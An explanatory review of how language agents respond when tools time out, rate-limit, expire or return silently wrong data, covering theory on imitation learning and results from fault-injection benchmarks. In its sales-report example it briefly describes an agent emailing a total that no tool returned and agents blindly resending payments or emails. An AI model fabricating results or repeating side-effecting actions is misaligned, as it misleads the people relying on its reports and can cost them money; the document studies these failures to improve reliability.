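# How language agents cope when their tools fail

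## What tool failures are and how an agent meets them

A language agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result. A tool is any outside software the model can send requests to, such as a database, web service, file system or mail program. Agents answer customers, book travel, write and run code, and do routine office work, and in all of these jobs they depend on software that their developers often do not control. Web services time out and limit the number of requests they accept. Credentials expire, data formats change without notice, and occasionally a service returns a wrong answer that looks right.

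A tool failure occurs when an agent's request is valid but the tool does not return a timely, well-formed, correct and current result. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BENCH2ROBUST* that most benchmarks, the standard task sets for testing models, assume that every call works. They add that developers typically build and train agents in controlled environments with reliable tools. Experiments can test whether such training leaves agents unprepared for failures in use, but the results are hard to interpret without some idea of what happens inside an agent when a call goes wrong.

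### The agent loop

The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model needs one, it writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so an ordinary program, the client, runs it and appends whatever comes back to the conversation. The client then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes its next step, such as another call or an answer to the user. The ordered record of a run's messages, calls and results is called its trajectory.

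Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the format of tool calls and their results. The model's request contains an identifier, a tool name and an input. The client's reply contains the same identifier, the result and an optional flag, `is_error`, which the developer sets to true when the tool fails.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes how a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. It calls the first request to the model that contains a failed result the decision step. At that step the model can repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool or answer in words. If the client wrote only "request failed", the model has no other information about the failure. If the text looks like a normal result, the model cannot tell that the call failed.

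The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Errors* page recommends that tool builders put a recovery hint in the error's message text, because that text is "the only thing the model has to work with". In the page's example, an agent asks a note-reading tool for a note called "drafts", which does not exist. The tool returns an error that lists the existing notes, so the model can ask for one of them. If the error said only "not found", the model would have to guess. The page also describes protocol errors, which go to the surrounding program and which the model never sees.

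An agent's response to an error depends on where the message appears as well as how it is worded. Woo and colleagues gave six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters a temporary error in the usual place, the tool result, and five of the six correctly repeated the failed call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers deleted the failed exchange and restated the same error as a note in the user's message, those five models took the correct next step almost every time.

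### A sales report, with six faults

To see the different ways tools can fail, suppose a manager asks an agent to total September's sales, convert the sum from euros to dollars and email it to the finance department. The agent has a sales database, a calculator, a currency converter and a mail tool.

When the tools work, the run takes four calls. The database returns four rows, with amounts of 12,000, 8,500, 15,250 and 4,250 euros. The calculator returns their sum, 40,000. The converter applies a rate of 1.10 and returns 44,000 dollars. The mail tool returns a confirmation number, and the agent tells the manager that it has sent the figure.

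In the examples below, one tool fails at a time. The messages are invented, but the explicit ones follow the pattern of those Chen and colleagues give agents in their experiments. Numbers such as 429 are HTTP status codes, which web servers use to report the result of a request.

| Fault | Text the agent would see | Error signal? | Will the same call work if repeated? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
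| Timeout (database) | "Error: request timed out after 30 s" | Yes | Probably | Retry |
| Rate limit (converter) | "HTTP 429: too many requests" | Yes | Yes, after a pause | Wait, then retry |
| Renamed parameter (database) | "Error: unknown field 'month'; required field 'period' missing" | Yes | No | Correct the call |
| Expired credential (database) | "HTTP 401: access token expired" | Yes | No | Switch to another tool that holds the same data; if there is none, stop and report |
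| Truncated result (database) | Two rows: 12,000 and 8,500 | No | Perhaps | Check the number of rows, then retry or switch |
| Stale value (converter) | "Rate 1.04; result 41,600 dollars" | No | Not until the tool refreshes its data | Compare with another source, then switch or report the doubt |

An agent that accepts the truncated result will total its two rows correctly, convert the 20,500 euros correctly and email a figure of 22,550 dollars, about half the true amount. Researchers call this a cascade, in which one wrong result becomes the input of later steps and makes their results wrong too.

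### Is there a signal, and will repeating help?

The six faults differ in two ways. A failure is explicit if it comes with an error signal, such as a timeout message or an HTTP 503, and silent if the tool returns a well-formed result whose content is wrong, stale or incomplete. It is transient if it can clear when the agent repeats the call, and permanent if it will last for the whole task. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these distinctions to define the four kinds of fault in its benchmark, ToolMaze.

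When a failure is explicit, the right response is fairly clear. If the problem is temporary, the agent should retry. If it is lasting and the error message identifies something in the request that must change, such as the renamed parameter, the agent should correct the call. If the lasting problem is in the tool, the agent should switch to another tool that can do the same job. Chen and colleagues, for instance, added five alternative tools to a simulated shop, including one that finds a product by name where the usual tool needs the product's number. If there is no alternative, the agent should stop and report what failed. The published schemes each cover some of these four responses. Chen and colleagues distinguish retrying, switching and abstaining. Woo and colleagues score repeating the call, changing it and stopping. They set aside errors that have no single correct answer as ambiguous.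 When a file is missing, for example, the agent might need to try another path, use another command or report to the user.

Silent failures call for the same four responses, but the agent has to notice them first, and some are much harder to notice than others. The corruptions in ToolMaze include results with required fields missing, results that contradict themselves and results that break the laws of physics. A careful reader could catch many of these from the text alone. Chen and colleagues also use a subtler corruption that shifts a number by 10 to 25% and keeps it plausible. If the database in the sales example returned 13,800 instead of 12,000, the agent could detect the error only by checking a second source.

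Whether to repeat a failed call is also harder to decide than the table suggests, because the error message often does not settle it. Zhu and colleagues list HTTP 403, "forbidden", among the permanent failures, and an agent that keeps repeating the call in ToolMaze gets nowhere. Chen and colleagues also use 403, but in their setup most failures are drawn at random on each call, with at most two in a row on the same tool. An agent that keeps repeating a forbidden call therefore gets through by the third attempt, unless the experimenters have blocked that tool for the whole task. I would not call either setup wrong, since real permission errors are sometimes glitches, but a finding that some agent "retries too much" depends on which of the two it was tested in.

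Woo and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they wrote a program that sorts error messages by fixed rules about their wording. They tested it on ToolMaze's explicit errors, which they had not seen while writing the rules. The program attached the correct guidance to 29.8% of the errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9% and none to 66.3%. Some of the errors got no guidance because the researchers had deliberately left out phrases that servers use for both temporary and permanent failures, such as HTTP 404. A language model can interpret wording more flexibly than fixed rules can, but it has the same text to work from.

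### When a timeout does not mean that nothing happened

Reading from a database changes nothing, so an agent can safely repeat a read that timed out. But sending an email has a side effect, which is a lasting change that a tool call makes in the world.

Suppose the timeout in the sales example happens at the last step, and the mail tool returns "request timed out after 30 s". The request may never have reached the mail server, the server may have queued the message to send in a minute, or it may have sent the message at once and only the confirmation was lost. The agent reads the same text in all three cases. If it retries, the finance department may get the figure twice, and if this were a payment instead of an email, the duplicate would cost money. If it does not retry, the department may get nothing.

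The agent should check the sent mail folder before acting, to find out whether the message went out. If it has no way to check, it should report that it does not know. Woo and colleagues would limit retry advice to calls that only read data, calls that have the same effect however often the agent repeats them, and calls that another system protects against duplicates.

Experiments mostly avoid this problem. When Chen and colleagues inject a timeout, the underlying operation never runs, so an agent can safely retry an order cancellation or a refund. They acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption, and it means their pass rates cannot show whether an agent would charge a customer twice after a lost confirmation. Woo and colleagues did not measure side effects either.

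### Failures that are not the tool's

An agent can also cause an error itself by picking the wrong tool, leaving out a required argument or asking for a month that does not exist. Such mistakes are not tool failures, because the tool is working as designed when it returns the error, but they look much the same in the conversation. Anthropic's documentation gives two sample errors, one from a weather service that is down (HTTP 500) and one from a call in which the model left out the location, and both carry the same is_error flag. A proposal for the Model Context Protocol likewise uses one flag for service failures and invalid inputs.

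The renamed parameter is a borderline case. The agent wrote "month" because the tool's description required it, so its request was valid as far as it could know, and the fault counts as a tool failure. If the description had required "period" all along, the same error message would have come from the agent's own mistake. The agent should correct the call either way, but the difference matters to researchers studying how broken tools affect agents, and studies do mix the two. The errors that Woo and colleagues class as fixable include an edit that fails because the agent supplied an empty string, and some of their headline comparisons pool fixable errors with temporary service failures and refused permissions. They also report results by kind of error, so readers can separate the cases.

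The model can decide what to do when a tool such as the currency converter is down, but when the model's own service is down, recovery falls to the client. Woo and colleagues describe one project, AgentChaos, that injects faults into the connection between the agent's software and the model, and that reports losses of up to 50 percentage points in tasks completed at the first attempt. That figure measures how fragile the whole system is, not how a model responds to a broken database.

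### Pass rates, recovery rates and what they leave out

The most common measure is the pass rate, the share of runs that meet a benchmark's rule for success. Researchers usually run the same tasks with working and with failing tools and report the difference in percentage points. On one set of 473 retail tasks, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, passed 71.9% with working tools and 25.2% when about four calls in ten could fail. This is a drop of 46.7 percentage points, or 65% of the pass rate with working tools.

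A recovery rate is the share of runs in which the agent recovered, out of those in which it met a failure. In the plain sense, an agent recovers if it completes the task correctly after the failure. Zhu and colleagues instead credit an agent with recovery if it gets past a transient fault by retrying, finds another path or rightly gives up on an unsolvable task, whatever happens in the rest of the run.

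Invented numbers show how far these measures can diverge. Out of 100 runs, 80 reach the broken tool. In 40 of those, the agent gets past the fault, but in 10 of the 40 it later makes an unrelated mistake, which leaves 30 successes. Of the 20 runs that never reach it, 15 succeed. The pass rate is therefore 45%. The recovery rate is 37.5% in the plain sense (30 of 80) and 50% by the rule of Zhu and colleagues (40 of 80).

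Even so, a task score doesn't show how a run failed. If the database times out in the sales report example, one agent might give up after a single timeout although a retry would have worked (abandonment). Another might call the database repeatedly until it runs out of steps. A third might email a total that no tool returned (fabrication). All three score zero. The manager can recover from the first two by asking again, but the invented total may end up in the accounts.

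Scores are most misleading when an agent stops. If the credential has expired and no other tool has the data, an agent that stops and explains why has acted correctly. ToolMaze counts such a run as a success when the task has no alternative path. The customer-service and function-calling benchmarks that Chen and colleagues build on give no credit for it, so Chen and colleagues left unsolvable tasks out of their evaluation of task success. Woo and colleagues warn against the opposite misreading of their own ToolMaze results, since a pass under a permanent fault means that the model stopped and the user still has no answer.

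## What theory predicts about long tasks and training on successes

Longer tasks need more tool calls, and each call is another chance for a tool to fail. Simple probability gives the share of tasks in which a tool fails and the share that a retry can save. Whether an agent will retry depends partly on its training. Research on imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying an expert, suggests that an agent may handle failures badly if the expert's recorded runs contain none.

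### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each tool call fails independently with probability p. All n calls in a task succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2% of calls fail, about 33% of 20-call tasks will have at least one failure.

If the agent repeats each failed call once, and the repeat is also independent, both attempts fail 0.04% of the time (2% of 2%), leaving the call blocked. Over 20 calls, this blocks about 0.8% of tasks.

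That figure assumes that every failure is transient. If 0.5 of the 2 percentage points are instead permanent failures, such as expired credentials, one retry leaves about 10% of 20-call tasks blocked. Further retries barely help, because the permanent failures alone block 9.5%.

| Calls in the task | Tasks that meet a failure | Tasks blocked after one retry, if all failures are transient | Tasks blocked after one retry, if a quarter of failures are permanent |
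|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the sales report) | 8% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% | 23% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% | 41% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to a model's own mistakes. A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without error, and raising accuracy to 99% extends this to about 69 steps. The paper offers the formula only as an illustration, assuming that accuracy is constant, steps are independent and the model never corrects itself. In its experiments, accuracy fell as runs went on, partly because earlier errors in the context made new ones more likely. For tool failures, the assumption of no correction matters most, since a single retry can cut the share of blocked tasks from 33% to 0.8%.

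Real failures are often not independent. Suppose all 20 calls go to one database, and the database is down throughout 2% of tasks. The same share of calls fails as before, but only 2% of tasks encounter a failure, and retrying doesn't help any of them.

Retries can also cause failures. Suppose a service accepts 100 requests a minute and agents send it 110 new ones each minute. In the first minute it rejects 10. If the agents resend rejected requests the next minute, the service receives 120 requests in the second minute and rejects 20, then receives 130 in the third and rejects 30. The share of requests it rejects rises from 9% in the first minute to 23% in the third.

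When a tool fails silently, the agent gets no signal to retry. If 2% of calls fail and a quarter of those failures are silent, about 9.5% of 20-call tasks will contain at least one wrong result, and retrying after errors won't correct these results.

### Why one mistake can cost the rest of the task

All of this assumes that the agent retries whenever it should, but a model trained to copy an expert may not. In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, researchers record what an expert does in each situation and train a model, the learner, to predict the expert's action. Fine-tuning a language model on a stronger model's trajectories is a form of behaviour cloning.

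Researchers call an agent's situation its state. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a language agent's state as its whole trajectory so far. An agent that has just read a timeout message is therefore in a different state from one that has just read four rows of sales figures.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the cost of a learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for a task of T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and 1 is the worst outcome. If the learner departs from the expert's action at a rate of ε, measured on the states that the expert visits, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

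Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of state it trained on. Its chance of making that first mistake at any given step is therefore at most ε on average. The mistake may take it to a state that the expert never visited. The training data contain nothing about such states, so in the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T × ε × T. This argument holds only if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, a restriction that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also notes.

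With an error rate of 1%, the bound on lost steps is 4 for a 20-step task and 16 for a 40-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the possible loss. If each mistake led to only one lost step, the expected losses would be 0.2 and 0.4 steps.

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game, they trained a steering controller on laps driven by a human. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained on its runs often got stuck up against obstacles, where the program had never been.

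### DAgger: training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and the researchers train a learner on the recording. The learner then performs the task, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. The researchers add these examples to the data, train a new learner on everything collected so far, and repeat. In the kart game, the learner no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

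To see why this helps, suppose the learner's error rate is ε on the states it visits itself. Starting from a run performed entirely by the expert, the learner takes over the first step, then the first two, and so on until it performs all T steps. Each change matters only if the learner and the expert disagree at the added step, which happens at an average rate of ε. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert finishes the task, the total extra cost is at most uTε.

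If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Giving up on a database query too early usually has a small u, because the agent can query again, but sending a payment twice may have a large one.

The guarantee also requires an expert who can label whatever states the learner reaches, and a learner that can reproduce the expert's choices in those states with few errors. The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss does not have this shape in its weights. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method on language agents, but it does not guarantee that the method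 will work for them.

Two groups have tried it on agents that fix software bugs. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first checked whether learners drift away from the expert's states. They converted the histories of many runs into vectors and found that the distance between learner and expert fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that. They then had a learner start each task and a stronger model take over at a random turn. They trained one 32-billion-parameter learner on 961 of these mixed runs and 961 ordinary expert runs, and another on 2,000 expert runs. The first fixed 4.6 percentage points more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set.

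Li and colleagues stayed closer to DAgger. At each turn they chose at random whether the learner or the teacher acted, and the teacher supplied the label either way. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the bugs. The same models fixed 22.9% and 23.4% when trained on teacher runs that had passed the software's tests. With the DAgger method, the smaller model's choices in the states it reached stayed close to the teacher's. With training on the successful runs, the two sets of choices became closer at first but moved apart again as training continued.

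The two groups' results support the theory's account of what happens after an agent's own mistakes. Neither group broke any tools, so the results do not show that the theory extends to tool failures.

### What a filter for successes removes

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, assert that existing training pipelines for agents optimise only for successful trajectories, and that this leaves agents unprepared for broken tools. The theory supports the second claim, at least in outline. In the original argument, the learner has to make a mistake before it reaches an unfamiliar state. When a tool fails, the agent can reach one even after a correct call. If its training data contain no failed calls, a low error rate on that data gives no assurance about how it will act after one.

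How a developer filters expert runs affects how many examples of handling failed calls remain in the training data. Suppose an expert performs 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, using tools that fail transiently on 2% of calls, and retries once whenever a call fails. About 400 first attempts will fail, spread over some 330 runs. If the developer discards every run that contains a failed call, this removes all 400 examples of how to respond to one. If the developer discards only the runs that ended in failure, this removes about 8 runs and keeps nearly all the examples.

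A developer can therefore teach recovery from tool failures without DAgger, by recording an expert that works with unreliable tools and keeping its repairs in the training data. DAgger would not help if the tools never failed in training, because the learner would never encounter a failed call. The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own runs. Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's, as Li and colleagues note, but an agent that practises in a simulator with perfect tools still gets no practice with broken ones.

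### How far the argument holds

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and it overstates the possible loss on most agent benchmarks. These typically give one point for a completed task, so a run can lose only that point, however early it goes wrong. Replacing the loss of T in the derivation with 1 gives a bound of Tε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, this means at most 20% of tasks fail, close to the 18% from the compounding formula. The quadratic bound is also uninformative on long tasks, because a run of T steps cannot lose more than T. At a 1% error rate, the bound reaches that limit at 100 steps.

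*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, copying need not scale badly even when every step counts. The older analysis takes the error rate per step as given and adds up the possible damage. The paper instead bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run, and shows that this chance need not grow with the length of the run. The learner must use the same policy at every step and be able to represent the expert, the expert must always act the same way in the same state, and training must use the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.

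When an expert acts at random, as a language model does when it samples its actions, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable, although it can fall to linear if mistakes are recoverable. A small model copying a much larger one may also be unable to represent it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this case and finds a limit to how far any efficient training method can keep errors from amplifying.

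More importantly for success-only training, the reassuring result assumes that the data are the expert's own runs in the environment where the learner will work. If tools fail in that environment, removing the failures from the data violates this assumption.

A stronger objection is that a language model has already been trained on vast amounts of text before fine-tuning, presumably including error logs, programming forums and code that retries failed requests. The kart controller, by contrast, was a linear formula fitted only to the recorded laps. The language model may be able to handle an HTTP 503 error even if its fine-tuning data never contained one. Fine-tuning on clean runs might preserve that ability, or it might make the model less likely to use it. The theory cannot settle this, because it assumes the worst about unfamiliar states.

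In Woo and colleagues' experiment with the placement of error messages, most of the models could evidently respond correctly but did not do so reliably when the error was in the tool result, where agents normally encounter errors. Training only on successes could produce that pattern, but so could other things, and the experiment did not vary the models' training.

The third objection is that successful runs often include errors and their repairs. In one of Lauffer and colleagues' examples, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before a stronger model took over and fixed it. The run passed the tests, so it stayed in the training data, with the learner's turns masked so that the learner would copy only the repair. Training only on successful runs can therefore still give an agent examples of recovery.

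But choosing training runs by whether they succeeded can also keep bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues found runs that passed the tests even though the agent had repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files more than 20 times in a row. These runs made up 8.5% of the training data for their 7-billion-parameter model. Removing them raised the share of bugs the model fixed on a smaller test set, SWE-bench Lite, from 11% to 17%. An agent that learns to loop like this may keep calling a tool that will never work.

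A run can also succeed by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that methods that learn to reach a goal by copying successful runs can learn arbitrarily bad actions when chance affects the outcome. Suppose an agent resends an email after every timeout without checking the sent folder. The run looks perfect whenever the first message was lost. If the developer keeps those runs and discards the ones that produced duplicates, the training data will make blind resending look safe.

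### What an experiment would have to show

If a model trained only on successes does badly when its tools break, the training may not be the cause, since the model might have done just as badly without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare at least two copies of the same base model, one trained on clean runs and one on runs that include failures and repairs. The tasks, the teacher and the amount of training should be the same for both. If the argument is right, both copies will do about equally well with working tools, but the performance of the one trained on clean runs will drop more when tools break.

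The comparison should also include the base model. If the copy trained on clean runs recovers less often than the base model, training on successes made recovery worse. If it recovers more often than the base model but less often than the copy trained on failures, the clean runs helped but left out part of what it needed. The test should include some kinds of failure that neither copy saw in training. Otherwise, the copy trained on failures might do well only because it has memorised responses to particular messages.

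Researchers could test whether the damage grows with task length by making one tool call fail at a fixed point and varying the number of steps after it. They would have to score each later step as well as the final result.

The compounding formula gives a baseline for judging recovery on long tasks. If 2% of calls fail independently, an agent that never recovers keeps about 67% of its normal pass rate on 20-call tasks, because about 67% of its runs have no failed calls. An agent that keeps 80% has recovered in about 40% of the runs with a failed call, assuming it would otherwise have passed those runs at its normal rate.

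## Benchmarks that break tools on purpose and measure lost success

The compounding formula shows how much success an agent would lose if it never recovered from tool failures. Researchers measure how much real agents lose by breaking tools on purpose. This method is called fault injection, and software engineers have long used it to test ordinary programs.

### A layer between the agent and its tools

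In a fault-injection benchmark, a layer of software sits between the client and the tools. It passes most calls on and returns the true result, but it makes chosen calls fail. To produce an explicit failure, it usually skips the tool and returns an error message. To produce a silent failure, it runs the tool and alters the result before returning it. The agent receives text either way and has no sign that the layer exists.

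In the sales report example, the layer could delete two of the database's four rows before the agent reads them, or block the currency converter and return "HTTP 429: too many requests". After the run, a program checks whether the finance department received an email with the figure $44,000. These benchmarks use simulated tools, so researchers know the right outcome and can replay each task with or without the fault.

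Some benchmarks test more than tool faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults into tools, rewords the user's request and repeats each run. It combines the three in a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k runs when the rewording has intensity ε and the faults have intensity λ. Repetition makes the measure stricter, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of single runs will succeed twice in a row only 81% of the time if the runs are independent.

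Zhu and colleagues describe AgentNoiseBench, another 2026 benchmark, as adding noise to both tool results and the user's side of the conversation. A comparison table by Chen and colleagues lists AgentNoiseBench's tool faults as timeouts, server errors, malformed responses, missing data and wrong facts. But the table isn't fully reliable, because it lists no server errors for ToolMaze, whose published error messages include HTTP 500, 502 and 503. AgentChaos disrupts the connection to the model instead.

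### Random faults can reward blind retrying

The simplest way to choose which calls fail is at random. By default, Bench2Robust, the framework of Chen and colleagues, returns the true result for 60% of calls and makes the other 40% fail in one of nine ways. Explicit failures make up 26% of calls: timeouts (6%), rate limits and server errors (5% each), malformed responses (4%), and refused credentials and changed data formats (3% each). Silent failures make up the other 14%: missing data and wrong values (5% each) and outdated values (4%). A run can contain at most five of these random failures.

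When errors are random, however, an agent can soon get past them by repeating the call, whatever the message says, as the earlier HTTP 403 example showed. An agent that retries without reading the error can therefore outscore one that reads "access token expired" and sensibly looks for a different tool. In real use, an expired token usually stays expired, so the agent that only retries would be stuck. Random errors can also penalize an agent that rightly retries after a timeout, if the retry happens to fail too.

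Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what each run requires of the agent. In one scenario, the original tool stays available, so retrying works. In another, they block a tool for the whole run but leave a second tool that can do the same job, so the agent has to switch. In the third, which they used only for training, they block every tool that could do the job, and the agent should stop and hand the task over. Random failures continue on any tool they haven't blocked.

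For each task in ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues decide beforehand which step fails and what text the tool returns, so every model faces the same fault. If several tools can do the same job, the fault occurs in whichever one the agent calls first, and the others keep working, so an agent can't avoid the fault by luck. This design makes models easier to compare, but the tests are narrower. Most ToolMaze tasks contain a single fault, while a run in Bench2Robust may contain five.

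Planned faults also let researchers check that a task is still solvable. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks in which every fault leaves at least one route to the right answer. For each candidate task, a program ran both the normal solution and the intended recovery to check whether they gave the same answer, and human reviewers then revised or removed tasks with problems. A failed run should therefore mean that the agent missed a route that was available.

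### How much success agents lose

Chen and colleagues tested seven open models from four families on ten sets of tasks, covering shops, airlines, telephone support and general function calling. In 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, the pass rate fell when tools failed. The largest fall was 46.7 points, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on retail tasks. The table gives pass rates for three of the models, first with working tools and then with failing tools.

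| Model | Retail, general requests (473 tasks) | Telephone support (114 tasks) | Function calling (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.9% → 25.2% | 21.1% → 19.3% | 31.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% → 58.8% | 36.8% → 25.4% | 59.5% → 26.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0% → 61.3% | 91.2% → 71.1% | 81.5% → 54.5% |

On the retail tasks, the three models have similar pass rates when the tools work, from 71 to 73%. When the tools fail, one model loses 47 points, another 14 and the third 10. A developer who compared them only by the usual benchmark score would not see this difference.

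Some of the 69 falls out of 70 are tiny, so the count alone is weak evidence. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's loss on telephone support amounts to two tasks out of 114. The single rise, by Qwen3-8B on an airline set, amounts to three tasks out of 50. An agent's results vary between runs even when nothing is broken, and Chen and colleagues put this noise at about 5 to 7 points on their smallest sets. The large losses on the large sets are well above that range.

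The default failure rate of 40% is also very harsh, since even a run of five calls has a 92% chance of meeting at least one fault. Chen and colleagues repeated the test at milder rates with Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 402 retail tasks. The model passed 64.3% of the tasks with working tools, 53.2% when 5% of calls failed, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%. The drop of about 11 points at the 5% rate is more worrying than the headline figure because it occurs in a much less extreme environment.

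Another variation helps rule out bad luck as the explanation. Chen and colleagues allowed at most three random failures per run and never two in a row on the same tool, so one immediate retry would clear any random error. The model still passed only 23.9% of tasks, slightly more than the 21.6% under the usual limits. Its runs also became shorter when tools failed, averaging 10.3 steps instead of 11.9. Retrying adds steps, so this model seems often to have ended the task or gone wrong early.

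Gupta found much smaller losses, but on easier tasks. He used 20 tasks, such as booking a meeting or finding the cheapest flight, and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In the main fault setting, about 17.5% of calls failed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell by 7.5% for one agent design and 10% for another. Rewording the tasks lowered the model's pass rate about as much as the faults did, from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest rewording tested.

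By the compounding formula, only about 46% of four-call runs would have no faults at that rate. The agents kept far more than 46% of their successes, so they must have recovered from most faults or been unaffected by them. How much they lost is uncertain, though. In a separate test with a mixture of faults at the same intensity, Gupta reports a pass rate of 96.25%, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 7.5%.

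### Brief outages, dead tools and wrong answers

ToolMaze separates different kinds of failure, so it gives a better idea of what agents find hard. Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools, 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity. At the lowest level, the agent calls about five tools in a fixed order, and no tool has a substitute. At the second, another tool or a short series of tools can replace one of the steps. At the third, whole chains of tools can replace each other. The highest level combines several such choices in tasks of about 11 calls.

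Each model attempted every task with working tools and with four kinds of fault. The table shows the pass rates of two models under the standard prompt, which did not mention that tools might fail.

| Model | Working tools | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68% | 35% | 12% | 10% |

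Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of the nine models when the tools worked. When a tool failed once with an error message, its score fell 28 points, below those of four other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell less than two points, which could easily be chance with 400 tasks. A brief outage is therefore not inherently hard for models of this generation. A warning in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to 75.5%. The model could apparently retry but often didn't without the warning, much like the models in Woo and colleagues' experiment with the placement of error messages.

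With explicit permanent faults, the simplest tasks offer no substitute for the broken tool, so an agent can succeed only by stopping. But the standard prompt requires the agent to complete every part of the request and doesn't mention stopping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 6% of these tasks, and some of its failures may have come more from following the prompt than from failing to recognise that the tool was permanently broken. On the other three levels, where it could switch to another tool, it averaged 34%, against 74% with working tools. The lack of an instruction about stopping does not explain this large drop.

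Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 55% of the tasks in which it could replace a single step, but only 23% of those in which it had to replace one chain of tools with another. To replace a chain, the agent has to abandon a partly completed plan and work out which earlier results it can still use.

Silent faults caused the greatest losses in ToolMaze, though they were not especially subtle. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the false results and instructed it to make each one detectable by common sense, without outside checks. They also told it to change the values that later tools would use, so an agent that accepted a false result could hardly finish the task correctly.

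Bench2Robust appears to show the opposite. Among runs of Qwen3-4B-Thinking that met a given type of failure, the pass rate was 34% for wrong values, 29% for outdated values and 21% for missing data. It was lower for explicit failures, ranging from 6% for server errors to 15% for rate limits. The most likely explanation is that silent faults in Bench2Robust often do no harm. The tool still runs, so an order that the agent cancels is still cancelled, and the task may not depend on the altered value. An explicit failure always stops the call. The comparison by type is also less precise because one run may contain several types of failure.

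These two results can both be right. An agent can ignore a wrong value that the task doesn't need and still succeed, but it usually passes on a wrong value that the task does need. A benchmark's average for silent faults therefore depends heavily on how often its designers corrupt something the task needs.

ToolBench-X also includes faults that change the form of a result, such as attaching a unit to the right number or placing it inside another field. The 12 models that Tian and colleagues tested completed 58% of tasks with these faults on average, but only 26% of tasks in which something between the agent and the tool dropped, renamed or shortened an argument. The first kind is probably easier because the answer is still in the text, while the second requires the agent to suspect that the tool received something other than what the agent sent.

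Gupta also compared kinds of failure and concluded that rate limits did the most damage. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.75%) and 79 of 80 with timeouts (98.75%), a difference too small to support a ranking.

Agents scored lower on longer tasks in several of these experiments, but broken tools don't explain all of the decline. In ToolBench-X, the best model's score fell from 57.7% on tasks with up to three tools to 46.2% on tasks with five or more. Tian and colleagues suggest that faults compound along a chain of tool calls, but they do not report scores by length with working tools, and longer tasks are usually harder anyway. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 87% of the simplest tasks and 61% of the most complex when no tool failed.

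### Do larger models recover better?

Zhu and colleagues claim that as models get larger, their ability to complete tasks improves 3.66 times as fast as their ability to recover from failures. They measure recovery with the recovery rate described earlier, which counts getting past a fault as a success even if the agent fails later. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, got past 85% of the explicit transient faults it met but completed only 68% of the tasks.

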